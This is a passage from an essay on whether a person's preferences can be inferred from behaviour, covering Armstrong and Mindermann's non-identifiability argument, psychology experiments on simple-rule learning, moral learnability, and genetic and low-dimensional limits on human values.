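Armstrong accepts that extra assumptions help, but he doubts that a few obvious ones are enough. Ruling out one reward function takes at most one bit of information, but a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one. An observer who kept adding assumptions until only the right reward function remained would, in effect, have written it by hand. Another commenter points out that the competence test could also mislead, because people's actions might be making the future worse than random actions would, for reasons nobody understands yet. An observer who used the test would then conclude that people want the worse future.

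### Whether the real values could be the simplest

Conjecture 9 may be false. Since a degenerate pair has to produce the policy, it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If that program runs the donor's real planner on her real reward function, a search that tries pairs in order of length could find the intended pair first, because each degenerate pair would contain the intended pair plus some extra code.

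Propositions 7 and 8 do not exclude this. Two of the three arguments for Conjecture 9 show mainly that the intended pair is complex and hard to find. But human behaviour is complex too, so the relevant question is whether the pair takes more bits than the shortest program for that behaviour.

The remaining argument, about biases, is better. The intended pair determines how far the donor falls short of her own wishes in each situation. This information is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because she never falls short under the first two and falls short by the same amount at every step under the last. If the pattern of real shortfalls contains information that her behaviour doesn't, the intended pair has to be longer than the degenerate ones. But if the shortest program for her behaviour already runs her planner on her reward function, the shortfalls can be computed from it with almost no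 extra code. The argument therefore works only if her brain isn't organised in this way.

The process behind a person's choices probably doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, which suggests a process with many interacting parts. The shortest program for it might not contain anything that corresponds to a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts count as the donor's values and which as obstacles to them, and the program's length wouldn't settle that. Even if the intended pair were the simplest, Proposition 8 would still apply, and the full reversal would be only a few bits longer.

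A further objection is that the argument proves too much. If simplicity can't identify a person's reward function, it seems unable to identify the laws of physics either. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, which together produce it. The same history could also come from initial conditions that contain all of it and laws that do nothing, or from a single law that lists everything that happens and no initial conditions. These degenerate divisions are only slightly longer than the shortest one.

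*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, replies that the choice between theories with identical predictions doesn't matter in physics. Its example is a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, so a physicist could use either one to make predictions. Preferences are different because a machine might take the reward function from a compatible pair and maximise it without the planner. Two pairs that predict identical behaviour could then lead to vastly different outcomes.

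But physicists also use laws separately from the actual initial conditions whenever they ask what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the only law is a list of everything that happens. Then changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which implies that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless. A wrong division between laws and initial conditions can therefore be dangerous in physics too.

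A better reason to treat the cases differently is that physicists can watch the same laws operate on many starting conditions, while an observer can't watch the donor's planner act on a different reward function. Physicists can therefore discard a supposed law that works for only one starting condition. The observer can offer the donor money or change her circumstances, but her policy already covers those situations, so he still sees only one result of her planner.

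### One switch with several explanations

The hidden reversal at 7,413 needed 20 extra bits because nothing in the donor's behaviour depended on that number. If her behaviour does change at a threshold, every compatible pair of planner and reward function already contains that threshold, so moving the switch from the reward function to the planner adds almost no bits.

Suppose a man receives an appeal from the same charity every month. He gives to the first ten and ignores all the others. This switch in his behaviour has at least three possible explanations.

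| What changes after the tenth appeal | Its place in the model | What a helpful assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| He has done as much for this cause as he wants to | Reward function | Block further appeals |
| He is tired of the letters and no longer opens them | Planner | Offer him a monthly standing order |
| He has come to believe that the charity wastes his money | Planner | Check the charity's accounts for him |

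Armstrong and Mindermann's model does not represent beliefs separately, so a mistaken belief counts as part of the planner. Each explanation needs the number ten once, plus a clause that sets something to zero after it, whether the value of a further gift, the chance that he opens the letter, or the probability that his money does any good. These clauses would be about equally long, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes between the explanations.

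Armstrong's essay has an even simpler example, a machine that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The machine might always want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to press the second. It might always want to press the second, but be forced to press the first until somebody presses the switch. Or the switch might change what it wants. Reading the machine's whole program wouldn't show which description is right, because the program specifies only which button to press.

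More observations of the man would help. If he starts giving again after six months without letters, he probably didn't have a fixed limit of ten gifts. If he starts again after reading a favourable audit, the belief explanation becomes more plausible. But the reward function can be changed to fit these facts too. He might value helping the charity only when it hasn't written to him recently, or only when he has just read an audit. Most people would find the first preference strange, because they regard tiredness as something that gets in the way of a person's wishes.

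That judgement is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and simplicity can't explain that agreement. Lewis's principles of charity serve a similar purpose. The man could also explain himself, but his explanation is more behaviour to interpret. An observer who accepts it has to assume that he understands his motives and reports them honestly.

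Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions even in familiar cases. In an example from a commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an observer might decide that a heavy coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because she can't wake up otherwise. But the same kind of reasoning could suggest that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, since anyone who tried it would behave as though they wanted more. Both conclusions fit what people do, but they treat different behaviour as irrational.

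Looking at how someone reaches a decision can sometimes show what they want when the decision alone does not. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are strong. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he will. She calls either way, but her calculations differ. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

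An observer who could see these calculations would know what she wanted if he had correctly identified which quantity represents her chance of winning. A variable's name might identify it in a computer program, but in a brain the observer would first have to work out what the activity represents. For the man with the letters, finding out whether he still opens the envelopes might be enough to tell what he wants.

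## Whether people prefer simple rules when they learn

The argument against arbitrary thresholds assumes that learners penalise complexity. For acquired preferences the learner is a person, so this is an assumption about human psychology. Psychologists have tested versions of it with categories, numerical relations and moral rules. Their experiments bear on whether people learn a switch when their examples contain one, and whether they add one when their examples don't.

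### Categories

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measured how hard people find it to learn categories defined by yes-or-no features. His 215 subjects looked at pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each "species", a screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, with members in the upper half and non-members in the lower half. The subjects then saw the same amoebas one at a time and had to say which belonged. Between them, they were tested on 41 types of category.

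The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large" has a complexity of 1, and "large and dark, or small and light" has a complexity of 4. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Subjects also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together these two factors explain about half of the variation in scores. Within each of the six families of categories that Feldman tested, complexity alone explains between 37% and 98% of the variation in average scores. However, some families contain only three categories, and a straight line can easily fit three points.

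Complexity only roughly predicts the order of difficulty of six categories that psychologists had studied since 1961, though Feldman claimed the prediction was exact. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable, so he used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas. He gives one category a complexity of 6, but "(not a and not c) or (c and not b)" picks out the same amoebas and has a complexity of 4. That is the same complexity as "large and dark, or small and light", which people find easier. The broad trend still holds, since the easiest of the six has a complexity of 1 and the hardest has 10.

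Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far the result extends beyond yes-or-no features. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested a wide range of two-dimensional categories, some highly irregular, and found that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

To apply Boolean complexity to the donor, suppose she sorts outcomes into good news and everything else by whether a patient recovers and whether that patient comes after the 7,413th. If her preferences never switch, good news is "the patient recovers", which has a complexity of 1. If she is indifferent after the 7,413th, it is "the patient recovers and doesn't come after the 7,413th", which has a complexity of 2. If her concern reverses, it is a recovery up to that point or a death after it, which has a complexity of 4. Indifference and reversal took the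 same number of bits in the earlier counts, but Feldman's results suggest that a person would find the reversal harder to learn.

Feldman's experiments are less informative about the threshold itself. The amoebas' features were plain to see, so nobody had to find a numerical cut-off. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this line of research as measuring a concept's complexity when it is built from simple perceptual features, so the results depend on the learner's primitives. Feldman's subjects had also seen the correct answer for every amoeba before the test. They learned complicated categories less well, but they never had to guess about a case outside their examples, whereas the donor has to when the charity first offers her more than 500 people.

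### Numerical relations

A different experiment did require such guesses. Psychologists at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and elsewhere showed each student a horizontal bar and asked for the height of the matching vertical bar. After each of 50 training trials, the student saw the correct height. The student then answered 50 questions without feedback, half of them about new widths. Those answers became the training examples for the next student, who didn't know where they came from.

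The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of numbers, with eight chains for each. By the end, 28 chains had settled on the rising line, whatever their first student had seen. Three had settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled. None of the eight chains that started with the U-shape kept it, and that is the closest of the four to a switch, since the relation reverses halfway along.

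This drift has a mathematical explanation. Suppose each learner starts with the same prior, updates it on the examples they see, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, regardless of the first learner's examples.

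The same could happen to a switch that parents pass on by example. Suppose a parent with a switch at 7,413 passes it on 90% of the time, and one in 10,000 children of parents without the switch acquires it. If every family starts with the switch, 39% still have it after nine generations and 0.6% after fifty. In the long run, about one family in a thousand has it. But if the first generation writes "stop at 7,413" in a book that every later generation reads, the number isn't lost. Laws and scriptures can preserve thresholds that would disappear if parents taught them only by example.

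The students were biased towards rising lines as well as towards simplicity. The falling line, y = 101 − x, takes barely more bits to describe than the rising line, y = x, but at least five of the eight chains that began with the falling line ended with the rising one. People seem to expect more of one thing to go with more of another. That expectation would favour "the more people saved, the better" over a reversal, even though the two rules differ by little more than a minus sign.

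*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes psychologists' two main ideas about how people learn such relations and connects them mathematically. One is that people estimate an explicit function. The other is that they associate inputs with outputs and respond to new inputs based on their similarity to familiar ones. The difference matters for the donor above 500. If she has learned the function "each person adds the same amount", she can apply it to the 7,414th person. If she relies on similarity, her experience with small numbers gives her little guidance about very large ones, and she might respond to them in almost any way.

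### Splitting one task into several rules

People sometimes learn separate rules for different parts of a task, with a sharp change between them. In one study, psychologists asked expert firefighters which way a simulated fire would spread when the slope and the wind pushed it in opposite directions. The experts expected it to spread uphill against the wind if told it was a back-burn, a fire that crews light to deprive a larger one of fuel. If told that an identical fire was one to be controlled, they expected it to spread downhill with the wind.

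Labelling a fire a back-burn makes no physical difference. However, crews set back-burns only in light wind, so in the experts' experience slope had usually mattered more for back-burns and wind more for other fires. The experts seem to have learned a separate rule for each kind of fire.

Novices did the same in the laboratory. They learned a U-shaped relation in which one label usually came with the falling half and another with the rising half. When a later test paired a label with the other half, people extended the half they associated with that label. Their answers resembled those of people who had learned only that half. *Population of Linear Experts* (2004) explains such results with a model in which people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex, using several linear rules to cover a relation that no single line fits.

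In this model, a preference for simple rules creates a switch, because two straight lines and a label are apparently easier to learn than one curve. In the earlier example, a charity prints its appeals on white paper up to the 7,413th person and on blue paper after that. If the donor learned a separate rule for each colour, she might help the 3,000th person when the appeal was white and refuse when a printing error made it blue. Her preferences would then be inconsistent as well as gerrymandered, because she would rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

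Not everyone splits tasks in this way. *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reports four experiments in which a significant proportion of participants learned separate rules for different contexts. Yang and Lee, in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, asked people to predict the position of a target that followed a sine wave. When a cue varied systematically with the target's movement, some participants used it to make their predictions and others didn't. When the cue was random, participants learned the task well without relying on it. In a further categorization experiment with usable data from 71 participants, splitting disappeared only when people learned the task quickly and became very accurate.

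People tend to split a task when a single rule is hard to learn and a cue helps them divide it. "Each person counts" is an easy rule, and a donor whose experience fits it has no obvious reason to switch rules at 7,413.

### Preferences people attribute to others

People also have to estimate one another's preferences, usually from very few choices. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum tested 480 people online with 11 scenarios. In each scenario, a character chose between two combinations of goods, and the participant then recommended one of two new combinations.

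Some of the goods were useful only in a fixed proportion, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. Bergen and colleagues model the value of A units of one good and B units of the other as

u(A, B) = min(αA, (1 − α)B)

where α fixes the proportion. For someone with one frame, two wheels are valuable and a third adds nothing. The value of another wheel therefore switches at a threshold, but the way bicycles work explains where it is.

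In three of the four scenarios of this kind, the model with the threshold fitted participants' answers better than two models without one. In all four scenarios where either good could replace the other, the best fit was a model in which every unit is worth the same. Three more scenarios involved goods whose extra units gradually lose value, such as days at the beach on a longer holiday. In two of these, participants answered more as if every unit were worth the same. People therefore noticed a sudden stop when there was a reason for it, but mostly overlooked a gradual decline.

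A simpler rule also explains the bicycle results. Just copying the proportion in the character's first choice predicted the participants' answers about as well as the model with the threshold, so the participants may not have thought about the point at which another wheel becomes useless.

### Moral rules

Children learn moral rules from examples too, and the examples rarely settle how far a rule extends. A child who sees adults scold people for breaking things might conclude that the rule forbids only breaking things, or that it also forbids standing by while things break. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that ordinary statistical learning can explain how people choose between these interpretations, so the distinction need not come from emotion or an innate moral grammar.

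*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes an experiment in which subjects saw violations where someone did something that caused a bad outcome. Subjects extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome.

The explanation relies on the size principle, which psychologists have also used to explain how people learn words. If examples come at random from everything a rule covers, an example that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one is more probable under the narrow rule. Suppose a narrow rule prohibits 20 kinds of action, and a broad rule prohibits the same 20 plus 20 kinds of failure to act. Each observed action is then twice as probable under the narrow rule. After five actions and no failures to act, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. Nichols (2015) argued in a talk, also called *Rational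 learners and moral rules*, that the principle could explain how children interpret rules from limited and ambiguous evidence.

This shows that people can add a boundary that wasn't in the examples. Nobody told the subjects that failing to prevent harm was allowed, but they drew the boundary between doing something and letting it happen, a distinction they already had.

The size principle can also favor a rule with a numerical limit. Suppose that as a child, the donor heard stories in which adults praised someone for rescuing people, always fewer than 500. If she assumed that the stories were drawn evenly from all praiseworthy rescues, a rule that stopped at 500 would make each story 2,000 times as probable as a rule that extended to a million. Three stories would outweigh a 30-bit simplicity penalty.

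That would be a poor assumption, because large rescues are rare. If 99% of rescue stories would involve fewer than 500 people even when everyone counts, each story favours the limit by only about 1%, and the child would need about 2,100 of them to outweigh the same penalty. Whether she invents a limit depends heavily on why she thinks she is hearing these examples and not others. In either case, the limit would fall near the largest number she had heard, so her upbringing would explain its location. If her examples stop at 500, the size principle gives her no reason to put the limit at 7,413.

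People sometimes need even less evidence than the size principle would require. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred a rule against acting, but not against allowing, from a single violation. On the figures above, one example favours that reading by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that the rest of the preference is learned, though an innate bias might also explain it. On their account, most moral rules people encounter forbid actions, so people expect the next one to do so too. Ayars and Nichols call this expectation an overhypothesis, a term from Nelson Goodman, who also invented "grue".

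If Ayars and Nichols are right, a person's simplicity penalty depends partly on which rules she has already learned. Someone who grew up with speed limits, tax bands and minimum ages might readily learn another rule with a numerical cut-off, though she would still need some evidence of where the cut-off was.

Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), also uses statistical learning to explain how people come to believe that whatever a set of rules doesn't forbid is permitted. A person who believes this doesn't extend prohibitions indefinitely beyond her examples. For prohibitions, at least, someone can therefore learn a sharp boundary even if nobody mentions it.

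### The argument from learnability

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argued that people can learn moral words only if there is a pattern in how those words apply, which would limit how irregular morality could be.

1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, and can then apply them to new cases.
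3. They could do this only if the examples followed a non-moral pattern that continued in the new cases.
4. So the use of these words follows a non-moral pattern.

Premise 1 isn't enough by itself. If it is true, one could in principle list every possible situation with its moral verdict, and the list would be a true generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such a list is not a moral principle, because it contains irrelevant details and explains nothing. No one could learn the list, either. If situations differ in only 30 yes-or-no features, more than a billion situations are possible. Without a pattern, 10,000 examples would give a learner no information about the rest.

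The argument's opponents are moral particularists, who deny that moral thought depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent of them, defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of one act but count against another or make no difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law. Illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but it can be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

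Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept holism, the view that a feature can count for something in one case and against it in another. Holism doesn't refute the argument. In the category "large and dark, or small and light", for example, being dark counts towards membership for a large amoeba and against it for a small one, yet a short formula describes such categories and Feldman's subjects could learn them.

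A more direct reply denies premise 3. On the particularist view of moral knowledge presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experienced judge of cruelty knows many ways in which an act's cruelty can matter, and these ways need not have anything in common. Knowing the word "and" is similar. A competent speaker understands it in "two and two make four" and in "the smoke rose higher and higher", although it doesn't simply join two statements in either. People use their experience by comparing cases, which suggests how a feature might matter in a new case but doesn't prove that it must.

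John McDowell argues that moral words follow a pattern, but that only someone who shares the relevant moral concerns can see it. A person without those concerns could study every past use of "cruel" in non-moral terms and still be unable to predict the next one.

These replies don't refute a weaker version of the conclusion. A competent judge has a finite brain that receives only light, sound and other physical input, so some program can map that input to the judge's verdicts without using moral vocabulary. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that there is a pattern in this sense. But the program might be about as long as a full description of the judge's brain, so particularists could also be right that nobody can state the pattern as a principle.

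### Patterns with a switch in them

Even if moral words must follow a pattern, the pattern can contain a switch. "Each person counts up to the 7,413th, and nobody after" is short, uses no moral vocabulary beyond "counts", and applies to every case. A learner who saw examples on both sides of the threshold could learn it. The learnability argument rules out only sets of verdicts with no finite pattern, and a rule with one switch, or even a hundred, still has one.

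Requiring consistency doesn't rule out the switch either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers without being inconsistent, although the principle may fail a separate test of impartiality. The donor can likewise apply her rule consistently to every offer. Any objection to her rule would have to rest on something else, such as fairness to the 7,414th person.

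Particularists have a better reason to object than Jackson, Pettit and Smith do. Particularists allow a person's need to be a reason for helping in one case and no reason in another. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those attracted to this view, called holism, agree that specific elements of the context typically account for such a change. If the 7,414th person is just like the one before, a particularist can ask what in the situation has cancelled the reason to help, and the donor can only cite the number.

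Learnability does count against a switch at a hidden threshold that a whole community shares. Suppose the word "matters", as everyone uses it, stopped applying to people after the 7,413th, although nobody had ever discussed a case involving more than 500. New speakers would have no way to learn this. If each picked a threshold at random from the first million numbers, the chance that two speakers would pick the same one is about one in a million. A shared threshold beyond everyone's examples would therefore need some other source, such as a common innate drive. This argument doesn't apply to a threshold that only the donor has, because her preferences don't have to match anyone else's.

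## What evolution and upbringing can build into preferences

The argument against arbitrary thresholds assumes that people learn their preferences, but some preferences may not be learned. A newborn dislikes pain without having seen any examples, and a teenager's sex drive arrives with puberty. Evolution produced both. Traits spread when their carriers leave more descendants, whether or not those traits follow the simplest rule that fits a set of data, so evolution could in principle have given the donor a switch that no experience would have taught her.

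### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most about six billion bits, far too few to list the connections in a brain. Many alignment researchers conclude that genes build a learning system and a fairly small set of innate drives, and that people learn the rest from experience. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, calls the source of these drives the steering system. It lies mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus and produces hunger, pain and other signals that train the rest of the brain. According to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay on how AI systems could learn human values, Byrnes describes this system in terms of thousands of lines of pseudocode.

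Pope and Turner's shard theory relies on a similar division. In its introduction to an interview with Pope, AXRP (2023) describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which draws on Byrnes and shard theory, proposes that values are mainly concepts people learn through language, connected to behaviour by associations with low-level reward signals. It describes its ideas as speculation far ahead of the science.

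A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* asks whether the complexity of human values is compatible with an argument that roughly limits how complex their innate part can be. The argument is that the genome is small, so whatever generates human values and can't come from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector.

That is still plenty of room for a switch. At the earlier estimate of 30 bits, the donor's threshold would need about fifteen letters of DNA. Real genes are far less compact, but the problem is connecting the switch to something that can trigger it, not storing it. Genes probably can't refer to concepts that each brain learns in its own way, so an inherited switch has to depend on a signal that inherited circuits can detect, such as blood sugar, warmth or the length of the day, and not on the number of people a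 charity has saved.

For evolution to preserve the switch, it would also have to affect how many descendants people leave. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection can't reliably preserve a trait whose advantage is below about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. In a breeding population of 10,000, the trait must raise reproductive success by at least about 0.005%. Stopping at the 7,413th person instead of the 7,414th could matter only to ancestors who had the chance to save that many people, and probably none did. Without that selection, mutations would gradually scramble the fifteen DNA letters.

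Evolution tends to lose mechanisms that don't improve fitness, so it has a kind of simplicity penalty of its own. But that penalty doesn't rule out a switch that does improve fitness, however odd the switch looks.

### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution made motivation depend on a few variables. Suppose n numbers describe everything that might motivate a person, but her behaviour depends on only k combinations of them. If k is much smaller than n, an observer has much less to work out. The essay suggests that this arrangement lets small genetic changes alter behaviour locally, and that people's inconsistencies are what one would expect from compression that loses information.

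The essay supports this with a theorem by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A learner can then do nearly as well as the expert after watching m demonstrations, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the shortfall the learner can tolerate, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and γ determines how far ahead the rewards matter. With the essay's values of 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for δ, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

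| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, or about 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing k from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 180, which the essay rounds to 200. It adds that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed". But the theorem states how many demonstrations are enough, not how many are necessary. A better method might need far fewer, so the formula can't show that complex values are unlearnable. The essay expresses confidence only in the direction of the effect, not in the numbers.

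The formula is also a poor guide to thresholds. If the learner already has a feature for "people saved beyond the 7,413th", the switch raises k from 10 to 11 and m by about 12%. If the learner instead needs a separate feature for every possible threshold up to a million, m rises almost 300,000-fold. Yet a theory with one unknown threshold has a VC dimension of 1, so it is about as easy to learn as a theory can be.

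The essay proposes a test of whether values are low-dimensional. As an observer collects pairwise comparisons, his predictions should improve quickly and then level off, after roughly 150 comparisons if k is about 10. That pattern could show that a few factors explain most ordinary choices. The test couldn't detect the donor's switch, because predictions about gifts to fewer than 500 people would level off at the same point with or without the switch.

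### Low-dimensional preference models

The essay cites two studies of language models as evidence that a few dimensions are enough. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or an AI system had preferred one to the other. A model turned each response into a list of numbers, 2,048 for the smallest model. Luo and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's list from the chosen response's list, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Each direction can serve as a rule for scoring responses.

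The first direction had the best overall accuracy, but one direction wasn't enough. With the smallest model, an ordinary reward model with a single scoring rule was right about user-friendliness only 51% of the time, while the best of the first 100 directions was right 80% of the time. Most of the directions that were best for particular qualities, such as humour or safety, came before the 40th, and using more than 100 brought no further benefit.

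Part of the benefit came from having many directions to choose from. After adapting to five examples of each quality, the 100 principal directions raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 71% to 90%, while 100 random directions raised it to 85%. The principal directions had a clearer lead with a larger model, reaching 93% compared with 88% for the better of two random sets.

The other study is much smaller. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared one small language model before and after fine-tuning, using 80 pairs of responses. He copied internal activity from the tuned model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much more strongly the original then favoured the preferred responses. At one layer, copying just four components of the activity had about the same effect as copying all of it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much of the activity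 those components contain, with about 15% of the variance in the text but a "variance ratio" of 0.986 in a table. If the table means that the four components contain nearly all the activity, the result is unsurprising.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) looks for preferences that one person has and others lack, which neither of the previous studies does. It models each person's reward as a shared direction plus a personal deviation. In one dataset, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, deleting all the personal deviations changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations gave no reliable benefit in a second dataset either. In artificial data with planted differences, a person's own direction beat someone else's by 40 percentage points, so the method can find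 individual preferences when they are strong enough.

This seems to support the view that people's values are simple and similar, but the fitted model predicted only about 67% of choices correctly in the first dataset. The remaining choices could be noise, or they could reflect preferences that the model can't represent. Eldagla and colleagues say that their tests don't exclude weaker individual preferences or ones that the data encode differently. Such tests could easily miss a switch that affects one person in rare situations.

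Some models have few dimensions by design. *From Weights to Words* (2026) restricts a preference model to a few named dimensions with opposite poles so that it can learn from feedback in ordinary language. That is a sensible way to reduce the data needed, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences have only a few dimensions.

Even if they do, that has little bearing on thresholds, because the donor's score depends on a single number, n, whether or not the score switches at a threshold.

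### Few dimensions but many bits

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* objects that a concept with few dimensions can have a long description. A language model might represent "elephant" as one direction in its internal activity, but sending an alien a single 16-bit number wouldn't explain elephants. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains what the model has learned about elephants, and the same is true of a direction for "good".

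In reply, another commenter estimates that an approximation of goodness takes at most eight gigabytes, since some models with a decent grasp of goodness fit into that space along with everything else they have learned. But eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, enough for about two billion arbitrary thresholds at 30 bits each. The commenter also expects fewer than ten factors to explain most of the variation in how good people judge actions to be. This is compatible with the first objection, since each factor could still take many bits to describe.

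A further objection concerns the step from simple rewards to simple values. The chess program AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, yet its learned judgements of chess positions filled a large neural network. A commenter on the essay makes the general point that what a mind learns also depends on its training data, which in a person's case are long and full of particulars. If "chance" covers random events in the growth of her brain, the description lengths satisfy, up to a small constant,

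K(values) ≤ K(reward system) + K(learning process) + K(experience) + K(chance)

A small genome limits the first two terms at birth but not the third. The 30 bits for a threshold could easily come from experience, such as her parents' scolding. They could also come from chance. If a neuron happened to respond only above a certain level of stimulation, she might have a sharp threshold that nobody taught her and no gene specified. But the threshold would apply to whatever that neuron responded to, which is unlikely to be the number of people.

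The commenter adds that, with unlimited computation, one could work out a person's values from very little information, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both her brain and her experience. No real observer can do this, so the practical limit on the complexity of her values has to include her experience.

The same commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck explains any simplicity in human values, because any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simplicity, whatever the size of the genome. If so, the argument against arbitrary thresholds doesn't need the genetic bottleneck, but it then depends entirely on how people learn, and enough experience can overcome a learner's bias.

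### Values that people can comprehend

Q Home (2025) argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that, by default, people care only about variables they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. A variable is easier to comprehend if it changes slowly and smoothly and doesn't have countless separate parts, and easier to influence if simple actions affect it. People are therefore likely to care about a diamond or the way it looks, less likely to care about an individual atom inside it, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between its atoms and other objects.

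Q Home argues that people couldn't have pursued something in the past if it was too hard to comprehend or influence, so it couldn't have become one of their values. Q Home adds that new values grow out of similar older ones, as a concern for subtle kinds of fairness grows out of a concern for simpler kinds.

This may not exclude the donor's switch. Although the switch isn't smooth and involves thousands of separate people, anyone who can count can understand it, and she can act on it by cancelling a standing order. Q Home also argues that if people's values had too little structure in common, they would feel like an endless list of obscure rules that nobody could remember. That is a good argument against a preference function with hundreds of arbitrary thresholds, but a weak one against a function with a single threshold, which is easy to remember.

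Two commenters object that people pursue things they don't comprehend. TsviBT's example is friendship, in which part of the point is that the other person can always surprise you. Davidmanheim's example is delicious food. People improved their cooking for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain responds to it.

Q Home replies that people who seem to care about something incomprehensible really care about its comprehensible properties. For example, a person can want a friend to stay the same person without knowing how the friend's mind works. The brain machinery that judges the flavour of food could count as part of a person's ability to comprehend.

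The reply about friendship is reasonable, but the one about food makes the principle much weaker. If comprehension includes every process by which a brain evaluates things, a person can "comprehend" a preference whose turning points she has never noticed. A cook may find that each pinch of salt improves her soup until one more spoils it. She can locate that point by tasting, but she could not have predicted it from her understanding of soup. Davidmanheim makes a similar point about extrapolation, arguing that someone who can judge cases within reach may know nothing about cases beyond it.

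A third commenter, Charlie Steiner, points out that the principle depends on the choice of conceptual language, so a variable that is simple for an AI system could be complicated for a person. This is the same problem as "counts" and "quounts". Q Home answers that people and AI systems share many scales of complexity, and that any of them would work if it started from properties that people find easy. This claim would need a proof, and the principle has no precise formulation yet.

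### Switches that pay

Natural selection can produce a switch in an animal that understands nothing about it. Many male house mice kill pups they encounter. This can benefit a male if the pups are a rival's, but would be disastrous if they were his own. In 1990, Perrigo, Bryant and vom Saal reported that males stop killing pups at about the time their own would be born, roughly three weeks after mating.

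The males' timing depends on the number of light-dark cycles since mating, not the number of hours. Artificial lighting can make these cycles shorter or longer than 24 hours. If the males' count were 20 cycles, a male on 22-hour cycles would reach it after about 18 ordinary days, and a male on 27-hour cycles after 22 and a half.

This is close to the kind of preference function that the argument was supposed to exclude. The mouse treats the same pup in opposite ways before and after a set number of days, and he didn't learn that number from examples. Specifying it takes only five bits, since it is a whole number of days up to 32. An innate clock can provide the signal. A male who switches at the right time has more surviving offspring than one who always kills pups, and he doesn't miss opportunities that a male who never killed a rival's pups might miss.

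Humans seem to have inherited a mechanism for recognising close relatives, but the evidence for a threshold is weaker. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the mind computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, which estimates how closely related that person is. They examined how people's experience of growing up with siblings related to their willingness to help those siblings, their disgust at the idea of incest with them, and their moral opposition to incest between other people. The study had more than 600 subjects, according to a press release by Estrada.

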